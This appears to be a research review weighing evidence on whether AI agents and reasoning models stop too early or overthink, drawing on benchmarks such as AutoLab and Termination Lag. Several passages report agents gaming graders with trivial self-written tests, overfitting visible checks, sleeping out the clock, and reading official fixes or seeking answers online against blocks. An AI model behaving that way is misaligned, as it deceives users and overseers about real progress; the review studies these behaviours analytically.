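*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that models quit too soon. Its benchmark has 36 optimisation tasks. Each starts with a working solution that could be much better, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up systems code, such as sorting or encryption, and four involve code for graphics processors. Ten are puzzles, such as sorting 16 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and seven involve training or serving machine learning models. The agent can measure its progress with a local script any number of times, but a hidden test determines the final score.

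When the goal is speed, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)},$$

where m is the agent's runtime, m_B is the runtime of the starting program and m_R is that of a reference solution written by a person. An agent that matches the reference scores 0.5, and the score cannot go below 0 or above 1. Because of the logarithms, each halving of the runtime earns the same credit, however few milliseconds it saves. That favours agents that keep going, since late improvements tend to be small in absolute terms.

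Xu and colleagues gave 17 models three runs at every task, all in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50. The median run took 57 steps for Opus 4.6 and 12 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.35. Both often submitted after very little exploration, with much of their time left. The whole evaluation took 2,544 hours, or about 1.4 hours per run, although even the smallest puzzles allowed 2 hours.

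GPT-5.4's average score rises from 0.36 to 0.53 if we count only its best run on each task. Luck explains some of that gap, as it would for any model, but the gap also suggests that the 0.36 average understates what GPT-5.4 can do.

One two-hour task shows how much extra steps can help. The agent has to speed up flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing a central operation in language models, in single-threaded C code. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution takes 100. In its best run, Opus 4.6 edited and measured the code 44 times in roughly 40 minutes and cut the runtime to 18 milliseconds. By the formula above, matching the reference would have earned 0.5, and the further cut added about 0.43. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 also beat the reference but stalled between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the measuring script once and stopped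 soon after.

Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts the final score better than the quality of the first attempt. By persistence they mean repeatedly measuring, making edits and using the results, which is close to the sense used here.

### Runs that scored zero

Xu and colleagues also read all 302 runs in which one of the 11 leading models scored zero, about a quarter of those models' runs. They sorted them into four groups:

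- runs that ran out of time or context without a final submission
- runs that submitted something too poor to score, or gave up without improving on the starting program
- runs that broke the task's rules, for example by calling a banned function
- runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a server error

The second group includes both agents that give up after ten minutes and agents that work hard but get the answer wrong, so we can't tell from the sorting how many zeros came from quitting.

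Running out of time, the opposite failure to quitting too soon, was common. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus frequently reached the time limit without submitting anything. Some of these runs contained very few actions because the model spent hours thinking between them. On the graphics processor tasks, 9 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12 runs hit the time limit after fewer than ten actions. Kimi K2.6 timed out on all three runs of one puzzle, after 2 to 11 steps. Telling these models to persist would not obviously help, since they needed to submit a working version early and then improve it.

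Xu and colleagues trace both failures to poor awareness of time. That seems plausible, because a language model has no clock and has to infer the time from its input. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps in view, and by a factor of 5.4 without timestamps or other cues.

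### Unused budgets elsewhere

As in AutoLab, most failed runs in *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ended before using up their budget. *EmbodiedLab* put seven recent models in charge of a robot arm in a simulated science laboratory. In 30 of the 35 experiments, the agent has to find something out, such as the concentration of an acid, within limits on both simulated and real time. Only 8.6% of the failed runs with a recorded end had used up their budget. For Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, the figure was zero.

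In the other five experiments, the agent's task is to get the best result the equipment allows, so it has to decide how many designs to try. In 80% of these runs, it measured at most one design. Among the unsuccessful runs that the agent ended itself, 51% had more than a third of the budget left.

Most of the failures came from trouble with the robot arm, so these figures don't prove that the agents quit too soon. Mistakes in handling the equipment, such as a slipped grasp or a part knocked over, were the decisive error in 62% to 80% of each model's failed runs. Gao and colleagues then took five of the experiments and had the software carry out every operation the agent chose. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90% and Kimi K3's from 0% to 70%. Persistence alone is unlikely to have produced those gains, because an agent that cannot grip a beaker may fail however often it tries. Spare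 budget might have helped with some of the remaining failures. The rules require the agent to put everything back in place, and even the three strongest models failed to do so in 21% to 45% of the runs that had otherwise succeeded.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, shows a similar pattern. Of its 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The agent had done at least some work in 97% of the early finishes. However, agents left work undone mainly because they didn't find a way to complete it. More actions might help an agent find one, but the agent might also use them to make more of the same mistakes.

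Agents can also give up on an idea long before they end the run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both runs used less than half of that money, although the agent could check its spending and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The more damaging decisions had come days earlier. In one project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

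Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents would not have reached a positive result even with several more weeks, because they responded to criticism by narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. If so, the unspent money was more a sign of the failure than its cause.

### Why models might stop early

One proposed cause is training that rewards a model for passing a check it can see. The most detailed description is Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, one practitioner's account of training and testing such agents. In the runs Fu describes, the agent guessed which tests a grader would use, wrote a couple of easy ones itself, and treated the task as finished as soon as they passed. It didn't tamper with any tests.

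Fu links this to reward seeking, a term from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research for a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In an example from Google DeepMind, an agent writes a test that an empty list should produce an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes this weak test but is useless. If training gives full credit for work like this, it also rewards the model for stopping there.

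Fu admits that the cause is still unclear, and other evidence fits the account only partly. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with practice cases to test against, then scored their work on hidden cases. The work scored 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones. In software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every practice check and scored zero on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues mention training on visible tests as a possible explanation but did not test it. The gap also appeared in models that worked almost until their time ran out, so relying too much on visible checks doesn't always make an agent stop early.

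Length penalties are another possible cause, and a little arithmetic shows how they could work. Suppose a correct solution is worth V to the user and each token costs c. With h₁(t) again standing for the hazard of finishing right, the next token is worth buying as long as

$$V\,h_1(t) > c.$$

(This rule assumes that the hazard is steady or falling. If a breakthrough becomes more likely later on, it can be worth pushing through a poor stretch.)

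Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a problem at a rate of 0.2 per million tokens and that tokens cost $10 per million. A solution then costs $50 on average, so a user who values it at $500 should want the model to continue. Now suppose that training deducts half the reward for a solution for every million tokens used. Under that penalty a solution is worth only 2 million tokens, or $20, so a model that learned the trade-off would stop at once. Stopping then is right under the training reward but much too soon for this user. In this example, a model quits too soon if it stops when the answer is worth more to the user than the expected cost of finding it.

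The harness can also encourage early stopping. Many harnesses come from tasks that end once the agent fixes one bug and submits a patch. Xu and colleagues found that models tended to submit too early in one of these, mini-swe-agent, so they rewrote its instructions to tell the agent not to submit the first version that passed. Scores varied considerably between harnesses, so AutoLab's ranking partly reflects the harness.

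### Does stopping early cause the low scores?

The AutoLab argument is weakest where it infers cause from correlation. Models that took more steps scored higher on average, but they may have continued because they kept finding improvements, while others stopped because they had run out of ideas. In the flash attention run, Opus 4.6 kept measuring while the runtime kept falling. We can't tell from that run how much Grok 4.20 would have gained from another 43 rounds.

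Some individual results also don't fit the overall pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a median of only 12 steps. On a task to speed up the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, Opus 4.6 scored zero in all three runs, while each of the other ten leading models averaged at least 0.35. Opus 4.6 also scored zero every time on a task to serve a language model faster, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both described as quitting early, averaged 0.31 and 0.34.

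The number of turns an agent takes is a poor measure of its persistence, because repeated work also adds turns. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign for command-line agents in which nearly all attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history failed. The agents lost track of their work and repeated parts of it, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

AutoLab also limits time, not tokens. The models ran through different providers, and a slower provider allows fewer steps in the same two hours. A model that thinks for an hour between actions looks inactive by step count but may be using many tokens. AutoLab is therefore good evidence about unused time but only indirect evidence about unused tokens.

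GPT-5.4 can apparently stop too soon on one set of tasks and work long and unproductively on another, which makes it hard to treat quitting as a fixed trait of the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, each with a 90-minute limit. GPT-5.4, running in the same harness as in AutoLab, averaged 302 turns per task, compared with 239 across all models, and passed one task. GPT-5.5 passed seven with an average of 208 turns, and Grok 4.5 passed 13 with 197.

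The cleanest way to test whether quitting early causes low scores is to stop models from quitting. Starace and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2025, removing the agent's ability to end its run and changing the prompt to encourage work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and that of the smaller o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hadn't been quitting early, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Since the prompt changed too, we can't credit the whole gain to the extra time, but o1 had clearly been stopping short of what it could do. When they tripled o1's time to 36 hours, its score rose by only another 1.6 points.

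The case that models quit too soon is strongest on tasks like AutoLab's, where an agent can measure its progress and nearly always has something left to improve. The case is weaker when the agent lacks a necessary skill or has the wrong idea, because unused budget is then little evidence that more work would have helped.

### Models released since

Newer models use more of the time they are given. AutoLab's main results cover models from early 2026, while Cole and colleagues tested fourteen later models on tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents ended 91% of the runs themselves by making a final submission, so they largely decided how much of the time to use. The table shows nine of the models.

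| Model | Share of time limit used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92% | 32.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 63% | 7.0% |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1% |

Across all fourteen models, the rank correlation between time used and score is about 0.85, but this is weaker support for the view than it seems. Most of the pattern comes from weak models that stop early, and they may stop because they are weak. Among the seven best models, the correlation is about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6.1 Sol while using a fifth less time. Fable 5.2 used more time than Fable 5.1 and scored much higher, but it is a better model in other ways too. The improvement is also hard to reconcile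 with Fu's impression that early stopping gets worse as models become more capable.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took a more direct approach and told agents how long to work. Each of their 222 tasks had three requested durations, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Fable 5.1 stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, usually after about 30% of the requested time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs.

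But Astra did not always fill the time with useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs that Astra had finished on time, excluding simple question answering. In 11 of them, the result was still changing near the end or a necessary job was still running. In another 24, the agent was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

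The longer requests seldom improved the results. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest request as on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks, stayed the same on 64% and fell on about 13%. Each task had only one run per duration, so some of the rises must be chance. Extra time clearly mattered on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. On most of the others, the agent either had already succeeded or was stuck on something that more time didn't fix.

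## The case that models carry on too long

The third view is that models use much of their token budget on runs where more work no longer helps. In some of these runs, the model already has a correct answer and keeps checking it. In others, it has stopped making progress but keeps writing until the budget runs out. Stopping sooner would save tokens in both cases, and would sometimes prevent the model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

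### Work after a correct patch

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long coding agents keep working on tasks they have already solved. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent repairs a real software project and its patch, the set of changes it made to the code, is checked with hidden tests. A logging program saved the patch after every step. After each run, Cim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on every distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour.

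The termination lag is S − F, where F is the step at which the first correct patch appears and S is the step at which the run ends. The table gives medians for 500 Python tasks (Verified) and 300 tasks in nine programming languages (Multilingual). The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Steps after it | Share of run after it | First edit already correct | Correct patch broken for good |
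|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% | 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% | not reported | not reported |

Agents spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading files and reviewing their changes. Late steps also use more tokens than early ones because the model rereads a longer history. Laguna's history on Verified grew by 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run, so more than 60% of its tokens probably came after the patch was correct.

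These figures overstate the waste, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and has to check its patch some other way. If it submitted its first edit without checking, Qwen3-Coder would lose 18% of the runs on Verified in which it eventually found a correct patch. Laguna would lose 52% on Multilingual, and a third open model, Seed-OSS-36B, would lose 62% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

Stopping an agent at exactly the right step would mostly save money. In the four Qwen3-Coder and Laguna settings, it would raise the share of tasks solved by between 0.4 and 4.2 percentage points, because it would change the outcome only of runs in which the agent broke a correct patch and never repaired it.

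### Thinking past the answer

The same thing happens within a single response. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Huang et al., 2026) reports that, in competition mathematics, five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. When that answer was wrong, stopping earlier would have saved tokens but not solved the problem.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often extra reasoning does harm. They cut off each reasoning trace after every step, forced the model to answer from what it had written so far, and noted when the answer was first right. If the full trace then ended in a wrong answer, they called it harmful overthinking, which happened on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Most of the tests used small models that answer questions about images, but the same effect appeared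 in text-only models. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised average accuracy by nearly ten percentage points.

Some of that gain comes from giving the model many chances to be right. If 20 forced answers each had an independent 5% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 64% of the time. Answers from neighbouring points in a trace are far from independent, so the true effect must be much smaller. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where they found less harmful overthinking. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is luck.

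*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses repeated forced answers to estimate accuracy at each point, which should reduce the problem. In six small open models, accuracy at the end of the thinking was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. Most late steps didn't change accuracy, but those that did were more often harmful than early steps were.

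### Runs that never finish

A run that is making no progress can waste more tokens than one that has already found the answer, because it may continue until it reaches the cap. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a much larger one. They used 200 problems from each of three sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) and AIME. They allowed the model between 256 and 4,096 thinking tokens, then forced it to stop thinking and answer. In another condition, they set no limit on thinking, only a 10,000-token limit on the whole response.

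On GSM8K and MATH-500, the model reached at least 95% of its unrestricted accuracy with 256 thinking tokens, the smallest budget tested. The GSM8K result is fairly firm, but the confidence interval for MATH-500 spans the full range of budgets, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The model could also keep working in its written answer after the thinking ended, so it may have used more than 256 tokens to solve a problem.

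The MATH-500 scores also look odd, because without a thinking limit the model got 62.5% on MATH-500 and 59.5% on the much harder AIME problems. The program that extracted the answers may have missed some correct ones on MATH-500, where answers can be algebraic expressions (AIME answers are always whole numbers). If so, the flat scores are weaker evidence of how much thinking the problems need.

On AIME, the runs split into two groups:

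| AIME runs with no thinking limit | Runs | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed their thinking | 113 | 96.5% | about 4,100 |
| Still thinking at the ceiling | 87 | 11.5% | 10,000 |

Oladri and colleagues conclude that more tokens do not help the second group, and estimate that stopping those runs at the start would save 43.5% of the computation. But 43.5% is the share of runs, and by the averages in the table, the unfinished runs used about 65% of the tokens.

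The experiment doesn't establish that more tokens would not help, because nobody let the unfinished runs continue past 10,000 tokens. A higher cap did help GLM-4.5-Air, which more than doubled its AIME score when Zeng, Hua and colleagues raised its cap from 16,000 tokens to 32,000. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their runs might have finished with substantially more tokens. They also had the model always pick its most probable next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition.

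In a repeat of the experiment with the same 200 problems and settings, 62% of runs finished, up from 56.5%. At least 11 problems therefore went from unfinished to finished, so the same problem can produce a finished run one time and an unfinished run another.

Oladri and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict from the first 150 tokens whether a run would finish. The best of the model's 28 layers gave an AUC of about 0.61. AUC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen run that finished as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen run that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

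A second set of probes read the activations at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens. They outperformed a classifier based on visible signs, such as repeated phrases, at eight of the nine. The average lead was only 0.035, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues also converted any AUC below 0.5 to the same distance above 0.5, so even a useless probe would tend to score slightly better than chance. An early-stopping rule based on these probes would end many runs that were about to succeed.

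### Reasoning that uses up the answer's budget

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a larger allowance of 32,000 output tokens for both thinking and the finished program. A model overflows when its thinking uses up the whole allowance and it writes no program. Most of the models rarely overflowed on simple functions, but some overflowed on more than half of the harder programming problems.

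Twist and colleagues found loops in 94% of the overflowing runs, counting a loop only if the repeated text covered at least 2,000 characters and cycled at least three times. Among runs that used more than 16,000 thinking tokens but still produced an answer, 99% had no loop. In these models, at least, a long verbatim loop is therefore a strong sign that a run will not produce an answer, while length alone is a poor one.

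Forcing the model to stop thinking and answer often helped. CodeReason-7B, a model trained for code, gained almost 20 percentage points on average under its best thinking limit. Llama-R1-8B went from using about 300,000 output tokens per correct program to 61,000. These gains arose partly because the alternative to a forced answer was no answer at all. Twist and colleagues also chose the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so an operator who had to pick one in advance would probably gain less.

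Stopping early did not help every model. Qwen3-32B rarely overflowed, and thinking raised its score by 25 and 30 points on the two hardest sets. Two prompts that told it to think briefly lowered its score by 17 to 19 points on average.

### A doubled budget that added almost nothing

Agents can get stuck in the same way over millions of tokens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries. The cybersecurity part covered two open models, called only Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 easier ones). Each model made ten attempts per task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

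When the testers raised Model E's limit to 5 million tokens, its success rate on Cybench barely changed, even though it had reached the earlier limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. This is better evidence than a curve drawn from long runs, because the testers ran the model at both limits.

The transcripts suggest that the extra tokens did so little because agents were repeating themselves. In 55% of Model E's runs, at least two consecutive pieces of reasoning were nearly identical, compared with 4% of Model F's. Model E also made the same tool call three or more times in a row in 29% of runs. In one transcript, an agent wrote that it was giving up, got no response from the system, and wrote the same thing again on the next turn.

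Model F quit more often, abandoning about 40% of its failed attempts and reaching the limit in only 19% of its failures on Cybench. Under one comparable setting, it solved about 8% of Cybench, while Model E solved about 10.5%. The gap was wider on InterCode, where Model F solved 56.5% and Model E 67.5%. Model E carried on longer and did somewhat better, so the results don't show that quitting was the better policy, although Model E used a lot of tokens for its small lead on Cybench.

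The testers also looked for unfounded claims, such as invented solutions, and found them in 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones. The high rate in successful runs suggests that the label also covered many harmless mistakes.

### Inverse scaling

The strongest version of the third view is that longer reasoning can make a model less accurate as well as more expensive. Researchers call this inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to elicit this effect and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In a controlled setup, they asked the models for more or less reasoning. In a natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter responses with the longer.

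In the simplest task, the model read about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant computer code or statements about probabilities, and then had to say how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length about the version with probabilities. In the long traces, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distraction. When Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution.

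In a second task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely fixed this.

The third task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model works out who lives where from a list of clues. Longer responses did worse in the natural setup, but the controlled setup gave mixed results. A model that makes a mistake often writes more as it tries to recover, so the natural setup can't show whether the extra length caused the mistakes or resulted from them. The counting task is better evidence because Opus 4 got worse with longer responses in both setups.

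These tasks were designed as traps, and the same models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. One safety-related result also worsened with longer reasoning. When asked how it felt about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of tasks, using models from 2025. When they added irrelevant or misleading text to the prompt, longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy. This evidence has the same weakness as the natural setup, because a confusing prompt can cause both longer reasoning and wrong answers.

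### What newer models do with more reasoning

Newer models mostly improve with extra reasoning or stay level, though the tests differ from those of Gema and colleagues. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The table gives results from three other benchmarks: *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests spatial tasks; *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests computer use when agents come into conflict; and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual puzzles.

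| Model and test | Change in effort setting | Success rate | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, *Mine Odyssey* | low to max | 35.0% to 50.6% | 1.8 times the dollars |
| Claude Sonnet 5, *CLASHarness* | low to high | 13.8% to 20.8% | 1.5 times the steps |
| Claude Opus 5, *CLASHarness* | low to high | 23.5% to 25.2% (not significant) | 1.4 times the steps |
| GPT-5.5, *An Exam for Active Observers* | none to extra-high | 2.4% to 10.6% | nearly 100 times the dollars |

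On the visual puzzles, Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when it spent 31 times as much per item. Models had trouble picking out the right details in the image, and thinking for longer about the wrong details doesn't help much.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tasks as well as averages. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. Each task had only one run per setting, so this isn't strong evidence that too much reasoning did harm. When they ran a similar test four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

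The extra cost is much clearer. On command-line tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort. Across all the models and benchmarks Sun and colleagues tested, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They got better value by starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a failure. An operator can do this only if they can reliably check the answer.

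### Tasks with no solution

Persistence has a further cost when a task is impossible, for instance because a necessary file doesn't exist. The hazard of a correct finish is then zero. If the model honestly gives up at a constant rate q and submits a false solution at a constant rate f, the chance that an unlimited run ends in a false solution is

$$\frac{f}{q+f}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a model produces false solutions at a rate f of 0.1 per million tokens and quits at a rate q of 0.4. One run in five ends in a false solution. If training for persistence cuts q to 0.1 and leaves f unchanged, half of runs do. A false solution may be a made-up answer, or one that passes the check because the model broke a rule. Training that makes a model less willing to quit therefore also needs to make it less willing to make up answers or break rules.

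Sun and colleagues measured a related behaviour, though on tasks that had solutions. The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro originally came with their full version history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but the block stopped it. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3% of tasks in the original version and 59.1% in the corrected one.

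Reading a project's history isn't necessarily against the rules, and repair work often requires it. But the result shows that more effort can change what a model tries as well as how long. If a task had no legitimate solution, a shortcut like this would be the only way to pass, so I would expect more effort to lead to more rule-breaking.

 

The experiment did not test that case, however.

### Frontier models and hard problems

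Most of the evidence for stuck runs comes from small or older models. Oladri and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and cited work showing that models trained on a larger model's output loop much more than the larger model does. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, overflow was much lower with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than with the 8-billion one. Models E and F are anonymous, but the references in the joint exercise suggest they date from 2025 or earlier.

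Newer models get much further on Cybench, the benchmark that Model E failed. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran recent models on 39 Cybench tasks with a hidden spending cap, usually $2.10 per attempt. They also worked out how many attempts would have succeeded under a cap of $0.80.

| Model on Cybench | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
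| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash clearly benefited from the larger budgets, while GPT-5.5 had little room left to improve. The comparison with Model E is rough because these budgets are in dollars and the task versions may differ. Still, Model E's wasted tokens seem to be due more to the model itself than to Cybench.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, in which an agent investigates an attack by searching security logs, and there more spending did not help. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The agent made about 500 more tool calls in total, but extra searches do little good if it has already missed the important record.

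The evidence on work done after a correct answer applies better to current models because it comes from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are recent, though neither is the largest in its family. This extra work matters less on hard problems because few runs succeed. If one run in ten succeeds and all runs are equally long, halving the successful runs saves only 5% of the tokens.

Using far fewer tokens on hard problems requires ending failed runs sooner, at the risk of ending some that would have succeeded. In the FrontierMath results from McFadyen and colleagues, which cover 100 runs, the first million total tokens of each run produced about 51 solutions, at no more than 2 million tokens per solution. The next 9 million produced 11 or 12 more, at up to 38 million tokens per solution. Someone with many routine problems should probably stop at the first million, but 38 million tokens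 may be worth using to solve a research problem that matters.

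## How spending changes as problems get harder

If models quit too soon, they should use fewer tokens on problems beyond their ability than on ones just within reach, whereas if they carry on too long, their token use should keep rising as problems get harder, even after success has become unlikely. Researchers have found both patterns. A drop in token use could be a fault or a sensible response to poor odds.

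### Apple's puzzles

The dispute took off in June 2025 with a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
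- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

The models, which included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 25 attempts at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

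As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens and their accuracy fell. Near the size where accuracy fell almost to zero, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they were mostly well short of their token limits. The drop in tokens was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that the models' thinking has a fundamental scaling limit.

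A small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy appear to collapse as puzzles get longer, but it doesn't explain why a model would think less about them. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) 73% of the time, an 8-disk one (255 moves) 8% of the time, and a 10-disk one (1,023 moves) about once in 29,000 attempts.

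### Output length and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen later posted that it was meant as obvious satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), but some of its objections are sound.

One objection is that the answers become too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the final list for n disks takes roughly

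$$10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. A 12-disk answer takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within 64,000, while a 13-disk answer doesn't. But the models began to fail at around 8 disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. The limit would matter much sooner if a model rewrote the whole list after every move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) estimates that 64,000 tokens would then run out at 7 or 8 disks, right where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen's first draft made a similar assumption. Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models actually skip the intermediate lists and go straight to the final one, and Lawsen corrected the comment.

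That correction suggests a mundane explanation for part of the drop. Shojaee and colleagues counted thinking tokens, which exclude the final answer. If a model stopped working through the moves in its thinking and went straight to the answer, it would use fewer thinking tokens even if its whole response got longer. This could only apply where the model already has a method, as it does for Tower of Hanoi.

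Lawsen's revised argument is that models choose to cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing a famous algorithm from memory is also much easier than carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

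Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models' errors came early. In the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. These failures therefore weren't caused by the models cutting their lists of moves short. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed.

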